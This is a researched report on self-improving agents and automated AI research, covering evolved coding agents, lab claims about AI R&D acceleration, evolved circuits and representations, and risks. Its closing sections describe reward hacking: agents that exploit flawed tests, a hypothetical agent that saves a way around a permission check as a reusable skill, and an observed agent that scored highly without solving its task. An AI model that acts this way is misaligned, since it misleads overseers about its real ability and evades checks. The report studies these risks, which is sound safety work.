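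To choose an agent, the program draws a random success rate for each one that is plausible given its clade's results, then picks the agent with the highest draw. The draws vary more for clades with few results, so agents from those clades still get picked sometimes. The program also tests agents on one task at a time instead of putting each new agent through a long series, so it can quickly stop spending money on a bad one.

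This estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To make the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues left out the results most closely tied to the score they were predicting. These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. When every agent counted equally, the advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

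Wang and colleagues then gave all three methods the same first agent, the same newer models and up to 800 tests. SICA kept running into errors on SWE-bench and stopped making progress before using all 800 tests.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor-hours | Polyglot | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | none | 20.3% | none |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
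| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The last two methods' scores differ by about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be chance. The saving in processor time is much clearer, though some of it comes from running tests and edits in parallel rather than from the better estimate.

In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the method raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Because of the concerns about that benchmark, Wang and colleagues also tested the agent on SWE-bench-Live, which has more recent tasks. Using GPT-5.1 Codex mini instead, the agent scored 27.0%, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader.

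The name also refers to a theorem. Wang and colleagues proved that knowing exactly how good an agent's best descendant would be is enough to reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that finding proofs uses no resources. In practice the program has only an estimate, so the Gödel machine's guarantee does not apply to it.

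### Hyperagents: editing the improvement procedure

Getting better at programming tasks helps an agent edit its own code, but getting better at other tasks, such as writing poems, does not. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Hyperagents* by making the improvement procedure editable too.

A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent received only the locations of the code and past test results, the number of rounds left, and an instruction that it could change anything. The system had no separate model with fixed instructions for reading failure logs. Its archive and method for choosing parents were similar to those of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

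On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly matching the earlier system. The researchers then ran them on two other tasks together. In one, the agent read a machine learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, it wrote rewards for walking, and in the final test, it wrote rewards for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on the test tasks over five runs, and higher scores are better.

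| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement. The first agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and a coin toss in the right format would score about 0.5. Hyperagents' advantage over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant on either task, but they reached that level without anyone adapting them. Their reward functions also usually taught the robot to jump, while those of the hand-adapted system often taught it only to stand tall.

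To test whether the meta agents had learned a general skill, the researchers moved them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds. The median improvement was 0.0 for the original meta agent and 0.630 for hyperagents from the earlier runs.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also transferred the two parts separately. The evolved meta agent, which makes the improvements, achieved 0.620, while the evolved task agent achieved 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. The evolved meta agents had written code to track scores across rounds and kept notes for later versions. One wrote that the round 55 agent was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that the round 64 agent was better balanced, and that the next version should combine their strengths.

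This is the most direct evidence so far that such a system can improve its ability to improve. But earlier experience helped less in longer runs. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, hyperagents with earlier experience scored 0.640 and those without it scored 0.610, which was not a statistically significant difference. The first agent had again scored zero because of its answer format, so much of the early advantage may come from having learned to notice and fix such basic faults.

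The search also improved an existing solution. Starting from a human-designed grader and an evolved meta agent, it raised accuracy on the full set of grading tasks from 56.1% to 60.1%.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They kept the tasks, evaluation methods and foundation models fixed, and in the main experiments they also fixed the rule for choosing parents. Demonstrating acceleration would require evidence that successive rounds of self-modification make progress faster and faster, not just that a useful skill carried over once to a new task.

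### Group-Evolving Agents: sharing what different branches learn

In a family tree, an agent inherits only from its own ancestors. If one branch invents a good editing tool and another a good way to run tests, no agent gets both unless a branch reinvents one of them. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades et al., 2026) removed this restriction by choosing two parents at a time and showing each the code changes, failure logs and test results of both.

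The program ranks possible parents by

$$\text{score} \times \sqrt{\text{novelty}}$$

Here an agent's novelty is how much the set of tasks it solves differs from the sets solved by the four agents most like it. The square root weakens novelty's effect, so performance matters more.

Weng and colleagues compared the group method with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, giving both the same number of new agents and about the same budget, roughly $13,000 for a SWE-bench run. The group method scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, while the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 56.7% and 68.3%. The group method's best agent combined eight of the nine most useful tools that the researchers identified. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had five, and the four it lacked had appeared in other branches of its family tree.

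The size of the SWE-bench gap is uncertain because the two scores may come from different sets of tasks. The 56.7% score corresponds to 34 of 60 tasks and the 71.0% score to 355 of 500, and neither percentage is possible with the other number of tasks.

Part of the group method's rise from 20.0% to 71.0% came from a better model that people had trained. Two-thirds of the way through the run, Weng and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both methods switched models at the same stage, so the switch contributed to each method's progress but doesn't explain the gap between them.

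## When AI systems do AI research

The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents rewrote their own scaffolds, but people still trained the models inside them. AI systems now do part of that work too. They speed up training code, choose experiments and write papers about machine learning. If they did all of it, a research laboratory could run as an AI-generating algorithm, with people supplying little more than the goal and the computers.

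### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs any version of the program and returns a score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the cycle that follows:

1. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others that may contain useful ideas.
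2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. One of Google's Gemini language models writes changes to the parent. A fast model makes many suggestions, and a slower, stronger one makes fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program. It can begin with quick tests, so that bad programs never reach the expensive ones.
5. The new program enters the database with its score and may become a parent later.

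The database borrows from MAP-Elites and keeps several populations that evolve mostly apart, so one early success does not dominate the search. Results on two mathematical problems got worse when the team removed the database and instead repeatedly asked for changes to the original program.

Google uses some of AlphaEvolve's programs in its own operations. One assigns jobs to machines in the company's data centres. It leaves fewer machines with spare memory but no spare processor time, or the reverse, and so recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit for an upcoming generation of Google's AI chips.

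AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit the chip. This made the operation 23% faster and cut the total training time of Gemini itself by 1%. Judging by these figures, the operation took up only about 5% of the training time, so no speedup of it could have saved much more than that.

Gemini models therefore helped to train their successors, but even ten successive 1% reductions would shorten training by less than 10%. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each round of this feedback takes months. The change made training faster but did not alter Gemini's architecture, learning algorithm or data. AlphaEvolve can only work on problems where a program can measure success, so people still have to find such problems and write the evaluators.

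### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist chooses its own research questions within a broad topic. Clune (2026) and colleagues at several universities and Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, described it in *Nature* in March 2026.

A language model first proposes ideas and searches published papers to check whether each one is new. Agents then write and run experiments as a tree search, in which each branch is a version of the code with its results. They debug versions that crash and build on versions that work. The search starts with a simple prototype, tunes it, runs the main experiments, and then removes parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered. Finally, a language model writes the paper, a vision model checks the figures, and an automated reviewer grades the result.

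In 2025, with the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers for peer review at a workshop on negative and unexpected results at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. Only one of the three scored high enough for acceptance, with 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and the team withdrew it as they had agreed to do beforehand.

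The successful paper tested a training penalty meant to help networks combine familiar parts in new ways, and reported that it did not help. Reviewers thought the negative result was worth reporting but wanted a clearer account of why the penalty should have worked. When the team checked the paper themselves, they found that some test data overlapped with the training data, and that the paper credited a well-known type of recurrent network to the wrong source. They also found naive ideas, faulty implementations, repeated figures and inaccurate citations across the system's papers.

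This was a fairly easy test, because such workshops accept most submissions and people picked the three papers from a larger batch. The team judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference. An independent trial of the system's first version went worse. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) found that 5 of 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and that the novelty check accepted well-known ideas as new.

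The automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers written by newer language models, so some of these faults may diminish, though the reviewer is also a language model. Even if the papers improve, the system would not be self-improving, because its findings about machine learning do not change the models or code it uses for the next paper.

### Choosing which experiment to run

Researchers need judgement as well as programming skill, because they can run only some of the experiments they think of. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this judgement separately from programming skill, using a benchmark of eight research tasks in areas such as choosing training data and training small language models. The model under test describes experiments in words and interprets the results, but another model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use one graphics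 processor for up to 40 hours.

The researchers recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same programming model. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. The main measure is

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{processor-hours the expert needed}}{\text{processor-hours the model needed}}$$

where both numbers refer to reaching the same score. If the expert reached a final score after 40 hours and the model got there in 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model never gets there, the comparison uses the model's own final score instead. The averaging treats ratios symmetrically, so being twice as fast on one task and half as fast on another gives a multiplier of 1.

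Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. These trends are compatible because progress on a task usually slows over time, so a small advantage in score can correspond to many hours of computation.

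Jaffe and Sherburn also assessed how original the work was by having a model search the literature and sort 540 of the AI systems' submissions into four classes, from tuning a known recipe to inventing a new component. None of the 540 contained an invention, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs. The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned known recipes, 72% combined known parts in new ways and 8% modified known parts. The tasks may reward combining known parts more than inventing new ones, at least within 40 hours.

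The experts were still better in other ways. The strongest measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The models also depended on having a clear score to aim for. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

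TasteVal gives each model a problem to solve, so it does not test whether the model can find one worth solving. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing this in *TASTE*, where they asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for the researchers' agreement with one another. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, whose preferred proposals might not have led to the best results.

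### What the laboratories report

In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously* (2026), "leading" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction, under human supervision. Claude models have improved quickly on well-defined tasks. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* describes an internal optimisation test on which a skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Claude Opus 4 achieved about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. The article also reports that people remain involved because they are better at deciding which problems are worth solving.

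METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

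If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, development would be faster by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. METR's central estimate is higher, so if that estimate and the 26% are both roughly right, AI must also be speeding up the work that people lead.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

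Google DeepMind's statements are harder to reconcile. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company said its progress had not sped up significantly. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing power and organisational investment. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

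Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI assistance might be an important reason progress stayed steady. The companies also define recursive self-improvement differently. ABC News notes that some count any contribution by AI to improving models, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process. Without a shared definition, readers cannot tell from the companies' figures which of them is furthest along. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the trend and depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer.

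### Companies founded for the purpose

Some researchers have started companies to automate the whole process. Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which raised $650 million. Its other founders include Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist of Salesforce, and Tim Rocktäschel, who worked on open-ended learning at Google DeepMind. Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, has set up a laboratory for self-improving AI.

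The similarly named Ricursive Intelligence, which Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini founded in 2025, uses AI to design chips that could then be used to train better AI. The 2019 definition of an AI-GA does not include hardware, but faster chips would speed up any outer loop.

### Applying the definition

AI systems have now done some of the work in each of Clune's three pillars. The table also covers goals and evaluation, which people usually supply to a search.

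| Part of the work | What AI systems have done | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Designed and tested new architectures in small models | Decide which designs to scale up |
| Learning algorithm | Found a reinforcement learning rule and improved training recipes | Choose the tasks used to judge them |
| Environments | Written simulated worlds, tasks and rewards | Decide what the training should achieve |
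| Goals | Proposed questions within a topic | Set research priorities |
| Evaluation | Graded papers and attempts at tasks | Write most benchmarks and judge the important results |

Different systems produced the entries in the middle column, and most of those systems worked on small problems. The best argument for calling a large laboratory an AI-generating algorithm is that it can combine such work in one process. The laboratory generates many candidate changes, tests them, keeps some and trains a new model, which then helps with the next round. Clune's definition allows people to write the search procedure, supply the computers and choose general AI as the goal, so human involvement does not rule a laboratory out.

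The more important question is who makes the choices within the search. In an AI-GA, an automatic rule decides which candidates to build on. At OpenAI, people decide which results to pursue and which systems to scale up, and at Google DeepMind they steer or contribute to most code changes. Anthropic found a similar division of labour in ordinary programming with Claude, where users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. By this test, the laboratories are still on the manual path, with AI doing a growing share of the work. AlphaEvolve selects its own candidates, but it searches for better programs of a kind that an engineer has specified, and none of those programs is a general AI.

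This answer could change soon. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the first 26%. The results on choosing between research proposals are a reason to doubt that assumption, since people still do that kind of work.

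Companies may also keep people involved in AI research after the systems can do it without them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer writes that, given the uncertainties about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan, 2026). A supervised laboratory would count as an AI-GA if the supervisors only stopped dangerous experiments, because the search would still be finding the system by itself, but not if they chose the direction of each round.

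A laboratory that ran without people would also need AI that could do everything human researchers do, including choosing the problems. Such an AI would already be close to general AI, and people would have helped to build it. So the laboratory might not meet Clune's definition until after the first general AI existed, and might then produce that AI's successors.

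## How the products differ from hand-designed systems

Compared with hand-designed systems, those produced by automated search have a reputation for being stranger, harder to understand, more varied, better fitted to their test and organised differently inside. A hand-designed system here is one whose architecture, learning algorithm and tasks people chose, even if training set its weights. The two processes need not produce different systems, because a search and a team of engineers could in principle arrive at the same network, which would behave identically and be equally hard to understand either way.

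### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

The best-known strange product is an electronic circuit described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997). Thompson used evolution to configure a chip whose logic cells can be rewired by software. The circuit had to output a steady high voltage for one of two tones, 1 kHz and 10 kHz, and a steady low voltage for the other. This is easy with a clock or an external timing component, but Thompson allowed neither. There were 100 cells available, each of which reacts within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to tell apart.

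A string of 1,800 bits described each circuit. The program started with 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip, and played five half-second bursts of each tone. It scored each circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the tones. Higher-scoring circuits had more offspring. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit made no visible errors.

Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that only 32 did. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse without them. They probably affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also used logic gates as analogue components, outside the design rules that let engineers treat them as simple switches.

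Thompson's explanation is that engineers cannot solve the equations for every piece of metal and silicon in a chip, so they divide a circuit into parts they can understand separately and limit how those parts interact. The evolutionary search selected circuits only by their measured results and needed no such limits, which is why the evolved circuit is strange and hard to understand. Later analysis explained how most of it worked but did not identify the physical effect that registers the length of a pulse.

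Thompson's circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range it had met during evolution, and made brief errors when hotter or colder. Later accounts have exaggerated this fragility. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, write that the circuit worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory. On a different part of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect, and a further 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. Because evolution had fitted the circuit to its test conditions, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, which might produce a sturdier circuit.

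### Strange solutions and the scores behind them

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 stories of surprising results from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. They picked these from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories show what can happen, but not how often.

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolution, scoring each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list counts as sorted.

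In another example, two-wheeled robots had to drive towards a light. In a classic design, each light sensor controls the opposite wheel and the robot steers smoothly. Many evolved robots instead spun their way to the light in loops. Spinning looked inefficient, but it still worked at high speed, coped better with differences between robots, and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners. People would not think of this solution first, but the experimenters found that a very large share of the possible settings produced it, while smooth steering needed finely balanced settings.

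Strangeness is a poor guide to quality, since the empty list is a bad answer to the real problem and the spinning is a good one. Strange solutions also don't require a search over designs. In a third story, a team used evolution strategies to train a player for the Atari game *Q\*bert*. The player found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the score rise rapidly, which raised the record from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Evolution adjusted a policy in this case, as ordinary training does. Any strong optimiser can exploit a flawed score, including one that trains a hand-designed network, but a search that can also rewrite the program or the body has more ways to do it.

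### Two networks that draw the same skull

The claim about internal organisation is harder to test, because two systems rarely behave identically. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a suitable case in Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred pictures. A small network draws each picture by turning the position of a pixel into a colour, so researchers can see what any neuron does by drawing its output at every pixel.

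Kumar and colleagues took a network that visitors had bred to draw a skull and rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing its calculations. They then trained a second network with the same layers, starting from random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent. The two pictures look identical.

The networks differ greatly inside. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, the neurons produce irregular, patchy patterns, and symmetry appears only in the final picture. Kumar and colleagues call the first organisation a unified factored representation and the second a fractured entangled representation.

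A simplified face with two eyes illustrates the difference. Let $x$ be the horizontal distance from the centre line and let $g$ draw a small, symmetrical spot. These formulas can draw the same eyes:

$$\text{Unified:}\quad g(|x| - a) \qquad\qquad \text{Fractured:}\quad g(x - b) + g(x + c)$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 3, both formulas put the eyes at 3 and −3. Raising $a$ to 4 moves both eyes outwards, but raising $b$ to 4 moves only one and makes the face lopsided. The second formula is fractured because it stores the same distance twice. It would also be entangled if changing $b$ altered something unrelated, such as the shape of the mouth.

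The researchers tested the real networks this way, moving one weight through a range of values while leaving the others alone and redrawing the picture each time. In the Picbreeder skull, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made an eye wink. In a Picbreeder apple, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing single weights in the copies distorted the pictures. For example, a weight that changed the size of the copied apple also changed its stem.

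Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the copy has tidy features spread across several neurons, which looking at single neurons would miss. Recombining the neurons' outputs mathematically made the patterns only slightly more orderly. When they changed groups of weights in random directions, the Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways and the copy still fell apart. Copies made with a more standard type of neuron were disorganised too.

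### What three pictures can support

The contrast is convincing for these networks, but the detailed comparison covers only three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), and the researchers judged most of it by eye. Each copy trained on every pixel it had to draw, so the experiment could not measure whether a disorganised network does worse on new inputs, which is the main practical reason to care about disorganisation.

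The choice of targets also favoured Picbreeder, because its visitors could pursue whatever images their networks happened to produce well, while networks trained by gradient descent had to reproduce someone else's finished picture. Comparisons between POET and direct training had a similar bias.

Besides the presence of a goal, the two networks differed in how they were produced. Picbreeder's algorithm starts with tiny networks and adds neurons gradually, and people choose which ones survive. Kumar and colleagues place the most emphasis on the order in which features were discovered. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like a face, so later features could build on that symmetry. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, without people, aimed directly at finished Picbreeder images. Its networks had significantly more neurons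 and connections than the originals, which suggests that evolution alone does not produce tidy networks. Thompson's circuit, which evolved towards a fixed target and had no clear modules, is consistent with this.

Picbreeder relied on human choices, which makes its result harder to apply to AI-generating algorithms. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder, replacing the human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. They judged the human collection more evocative and diverse. On their measure of visual variety, the models' choices scored 0.614 in the default setting, compared with 0.610 for purely random choices. Giving the models 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.665, but dull and noisy images also spread through the collection. These measures cover the pictures and their ancestry, so they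 don't show whether an automated version would produce networks as well organised as those from the human version.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had learned to count objects and animals separately. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but they argue that wider training can hide a fracture without repairing it, as the perfect copy of the skull does. That is possible, but it means that finding out whether a model is fractured would require examining its internals, because neither good nor bad answers can settle the question.

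### Follow-up work on tidy representations

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the hypothesis in causal terms: two networks can agree on all observed data and still respond differently to an intervention. The restatement is more precise but adds no evidence that large models are fractured.

By contrast, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes how transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can track independent parts of a situation in separate directions of their internal activity. For three parts with four possible states each, a joint description needs $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ dimensions, while a factored one needs only $3 + 3 + 3 = 9$. This does not directly contradict the skull result, because a network's activity could be orderly in this sense while a change to one of its weights still disturbed many things at once.

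The most direct follow-up suggests that gradient descent can do better with help. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a network to draw the Picbreeder butterfly while a second network tried to compress each set of its neurons' outputs into two or four numbers and then reconstruct them. They added the reconstruction error to the usual one:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

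Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added penalty. Irregular patterns are hard to compress, so the penalty pushes the main network towards regular ones. Its neurons reflected the butterfly's structure much better than those of a network trained without the penalty.

The penalty rewards regular patterns, so their appearance is partly built in. A test on arithmetic is more informative. Small transformers learning division modulo 97 typically memorise their training examples early but answer new problems correctly only much later, after about 79,000 steps in one ordinary run. With the best version of the penalty, the median run needed about one-twelfth as many steps as with a standard method alone. That count excludes the work of training the second network.

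Lehman and Stanley, who helped propose the original hypothesis, are among Sheppard's coauthors, so this is not an independent check. The result still counts against the strongest reading of their earlier work. If a penalty that people designed can produce orderly networks, open-ended search may not be the only way to get them.

### Where the difference shrinks

The skull experiment contradicts the usual claim that systems found by search are harder to understand than hand-designed ones, because its unreadable network came from ordinary training. Hand-designed systems are themselves only partly legible. DeepSeek's engineers can explain the number of layers they chose, but the weights were set by training and not written by anyone.

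How easy a generated system is to read depends largely on the form of the search's output, such as code or a neural network. DiscoRL's learning rule is hard to read because it is a neural network. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes its changes in ordinary code, so a programmer can see that an agent has gained a better tool for editing files. The code does not fully explain why the tool helps, since that also depends on the language model that uses it.

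How varied the products are depends on what the search keeps. In another story that Lehman and colleagues collected, MAP-Elites searched for the fastest way for a six-legged robot to walk at every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team assumed the robot couldn't walk without its feet touching the ground, but the search found a gait in which it flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. An archive covers cases that a designer would skip, and POET's population of specialists is varied for a similar reason. A search that returns only its top scorer lacks this variety, and one run by a language model may stay close to published human ideas, as ASI-Arch mostly did.

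Repeating a search may reproduce its level of performance more reliably than it reproduces a particular design. Three runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot ended with similar scores. Evolutionary searches that target images like those from Picbreeder, however, have tended to fail, although gradient descent copied all three Picbreeder images without difficulty.

The table compares typical cases, and many real systems mix the two columns.

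| | Products of automated search | Hand-designed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixes what | People fix the search space and usually the evaluation. The search fixes some of the architecture, learning rule, code or tasks. | People fix the architecture, learning algorithm and tasks. Training sets the weights. |
| Legibility | Good for code, poor for learned rules and some evolved circuits | Good for the overall design, poor for the weights |
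| Variety | Wide if the search keeps an archive of different kinds, otherwise narrow | Usually one main design per project |
| Dependence on the evaluation | The score shapes the design and often the weights too | The score shapes the weights, but designers can reject a design for reasons outside it |
| Repeatability | Similar scores are possible, but particular designs may not recur | The same recipe usually gives similar scores, with different weights |

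## Dangers particular to this approach

In a 2019 paper, Clune wrote that searching for general AI is more dangerous than building it piece by piece. Four of the paper's concerns are specific to search: general AI could arrive suddenly, competition could give it bad values, nobody might understand how it works, and simulated agents might suffer during the search. A search can also favour candidates that exploit flaws in their evaluation, and researchers have already seen this happen.

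### A sudden jump

A search for general AI might run for years with little result because it lacks some ingredient, such as a good way of generating environments. Once somebody adds that ingredient, the same amount of computation could start a runaway process. A Go program differs in this respect, because more computing power only makes it better at Go. Clune compares the danger to the science-fiction story of a scientist who starts an experiment, goes to sleep and wakes up to find it has created sentient life. He thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected signs of progress beforehand, but he did not rule out a large jump without warning.

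So far, progress in such searches has been gradual. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, one agent gained a tool for replacing part of a file, and Zhang and colleagues report that many later innovations built on it. The tool resembles a missing ingredient, but the best agent still solved only half the tasks. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quotes the computer scientist John Thickstun as saying that years of attempts to have models train and improve other models brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps. This gradual progress is only weak evidence against a jump, because Clune's scenario also begins with unimpressive results.

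*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes mathematical arguments that a system cannot improve without limit just by revising itself, and that it needs something from outside, such as new data, more computing power or feedback from an environment. But an AI-GA gets feedback from its environments by design, and a system could far exceed human ability before it stopped improving.

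A more practical reply is that computing power limits the process. *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Socher, the chief executive of Clune's company Recursive Superintelligence, as saying that self-improvement is "on a spectrum" and that the system still needs computing power. This should slow a process that has to keep acquiring hardware, but it would not prevent the jump in Clune's scenario, where the researchers already have enough computing power.

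### Selecting for the score

A search can select candidates only by what its evaluation measures. Suppose a candidate's score is

$$S = V + G$$

where $V$ is its real ability and $G$ is what it gains from flaws in the evaluation. The selection rule uses only the sum, so ten points of $G$ help a candidate as much as ten points of $V$. If flaws are easier to find than real improvements, the search will tend to find the flaws first. The candidate does not need to intend any deception.

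A flaw in the tests can strongly affect which agents the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses as parents. Its rule multiplies a factor based on an agent's score by one that favors agents with fewer children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks without exploiting the tests gets a score factor of 0.50. Suppose another agent can solve only 45% but exploits a flaw that adds 15 points. It scores 60% and gets a factor of 0.73, so if neither agent has children, the worse one is almost 1.5 times as likely to become a parent. Its descendants inherit the trick, and an edit that removed it would lower their scores.

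Ordinary training can also produce systems that exploit flawed scores, but a search that builds on earlier candidates can pass the exploit on to later ones. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) imagine two coding agents that both find a way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score and uses it again in later work. A new model trained on that work may then learn the same shortcut, and deleting the original skill would not remove the shortcut from the new model.

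In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues saw an agent get a high score without solving the problem they had set it.

As precautions, the researchers ran every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits a program's access to the rest of the computer, and set strict time limits and restricted network access. The archive recorded each agent's parent and code changes, so people could trace a fault to its origin and return to an earlier version. The researchers monitored scores and code changes and did not use the evolved agents in real software projects. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour.

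These precautions have limits. A sandbox restricts the damage an agent can do during the search, but it doesn't stop the search from selecting a flawed agent. A record of code changes helps only if someone notices a problem. People watched the process, but no one had to approve a change before the search built on it. Zhang and colleagues are confident that their experiments were safe but warn that larger versions might not be.

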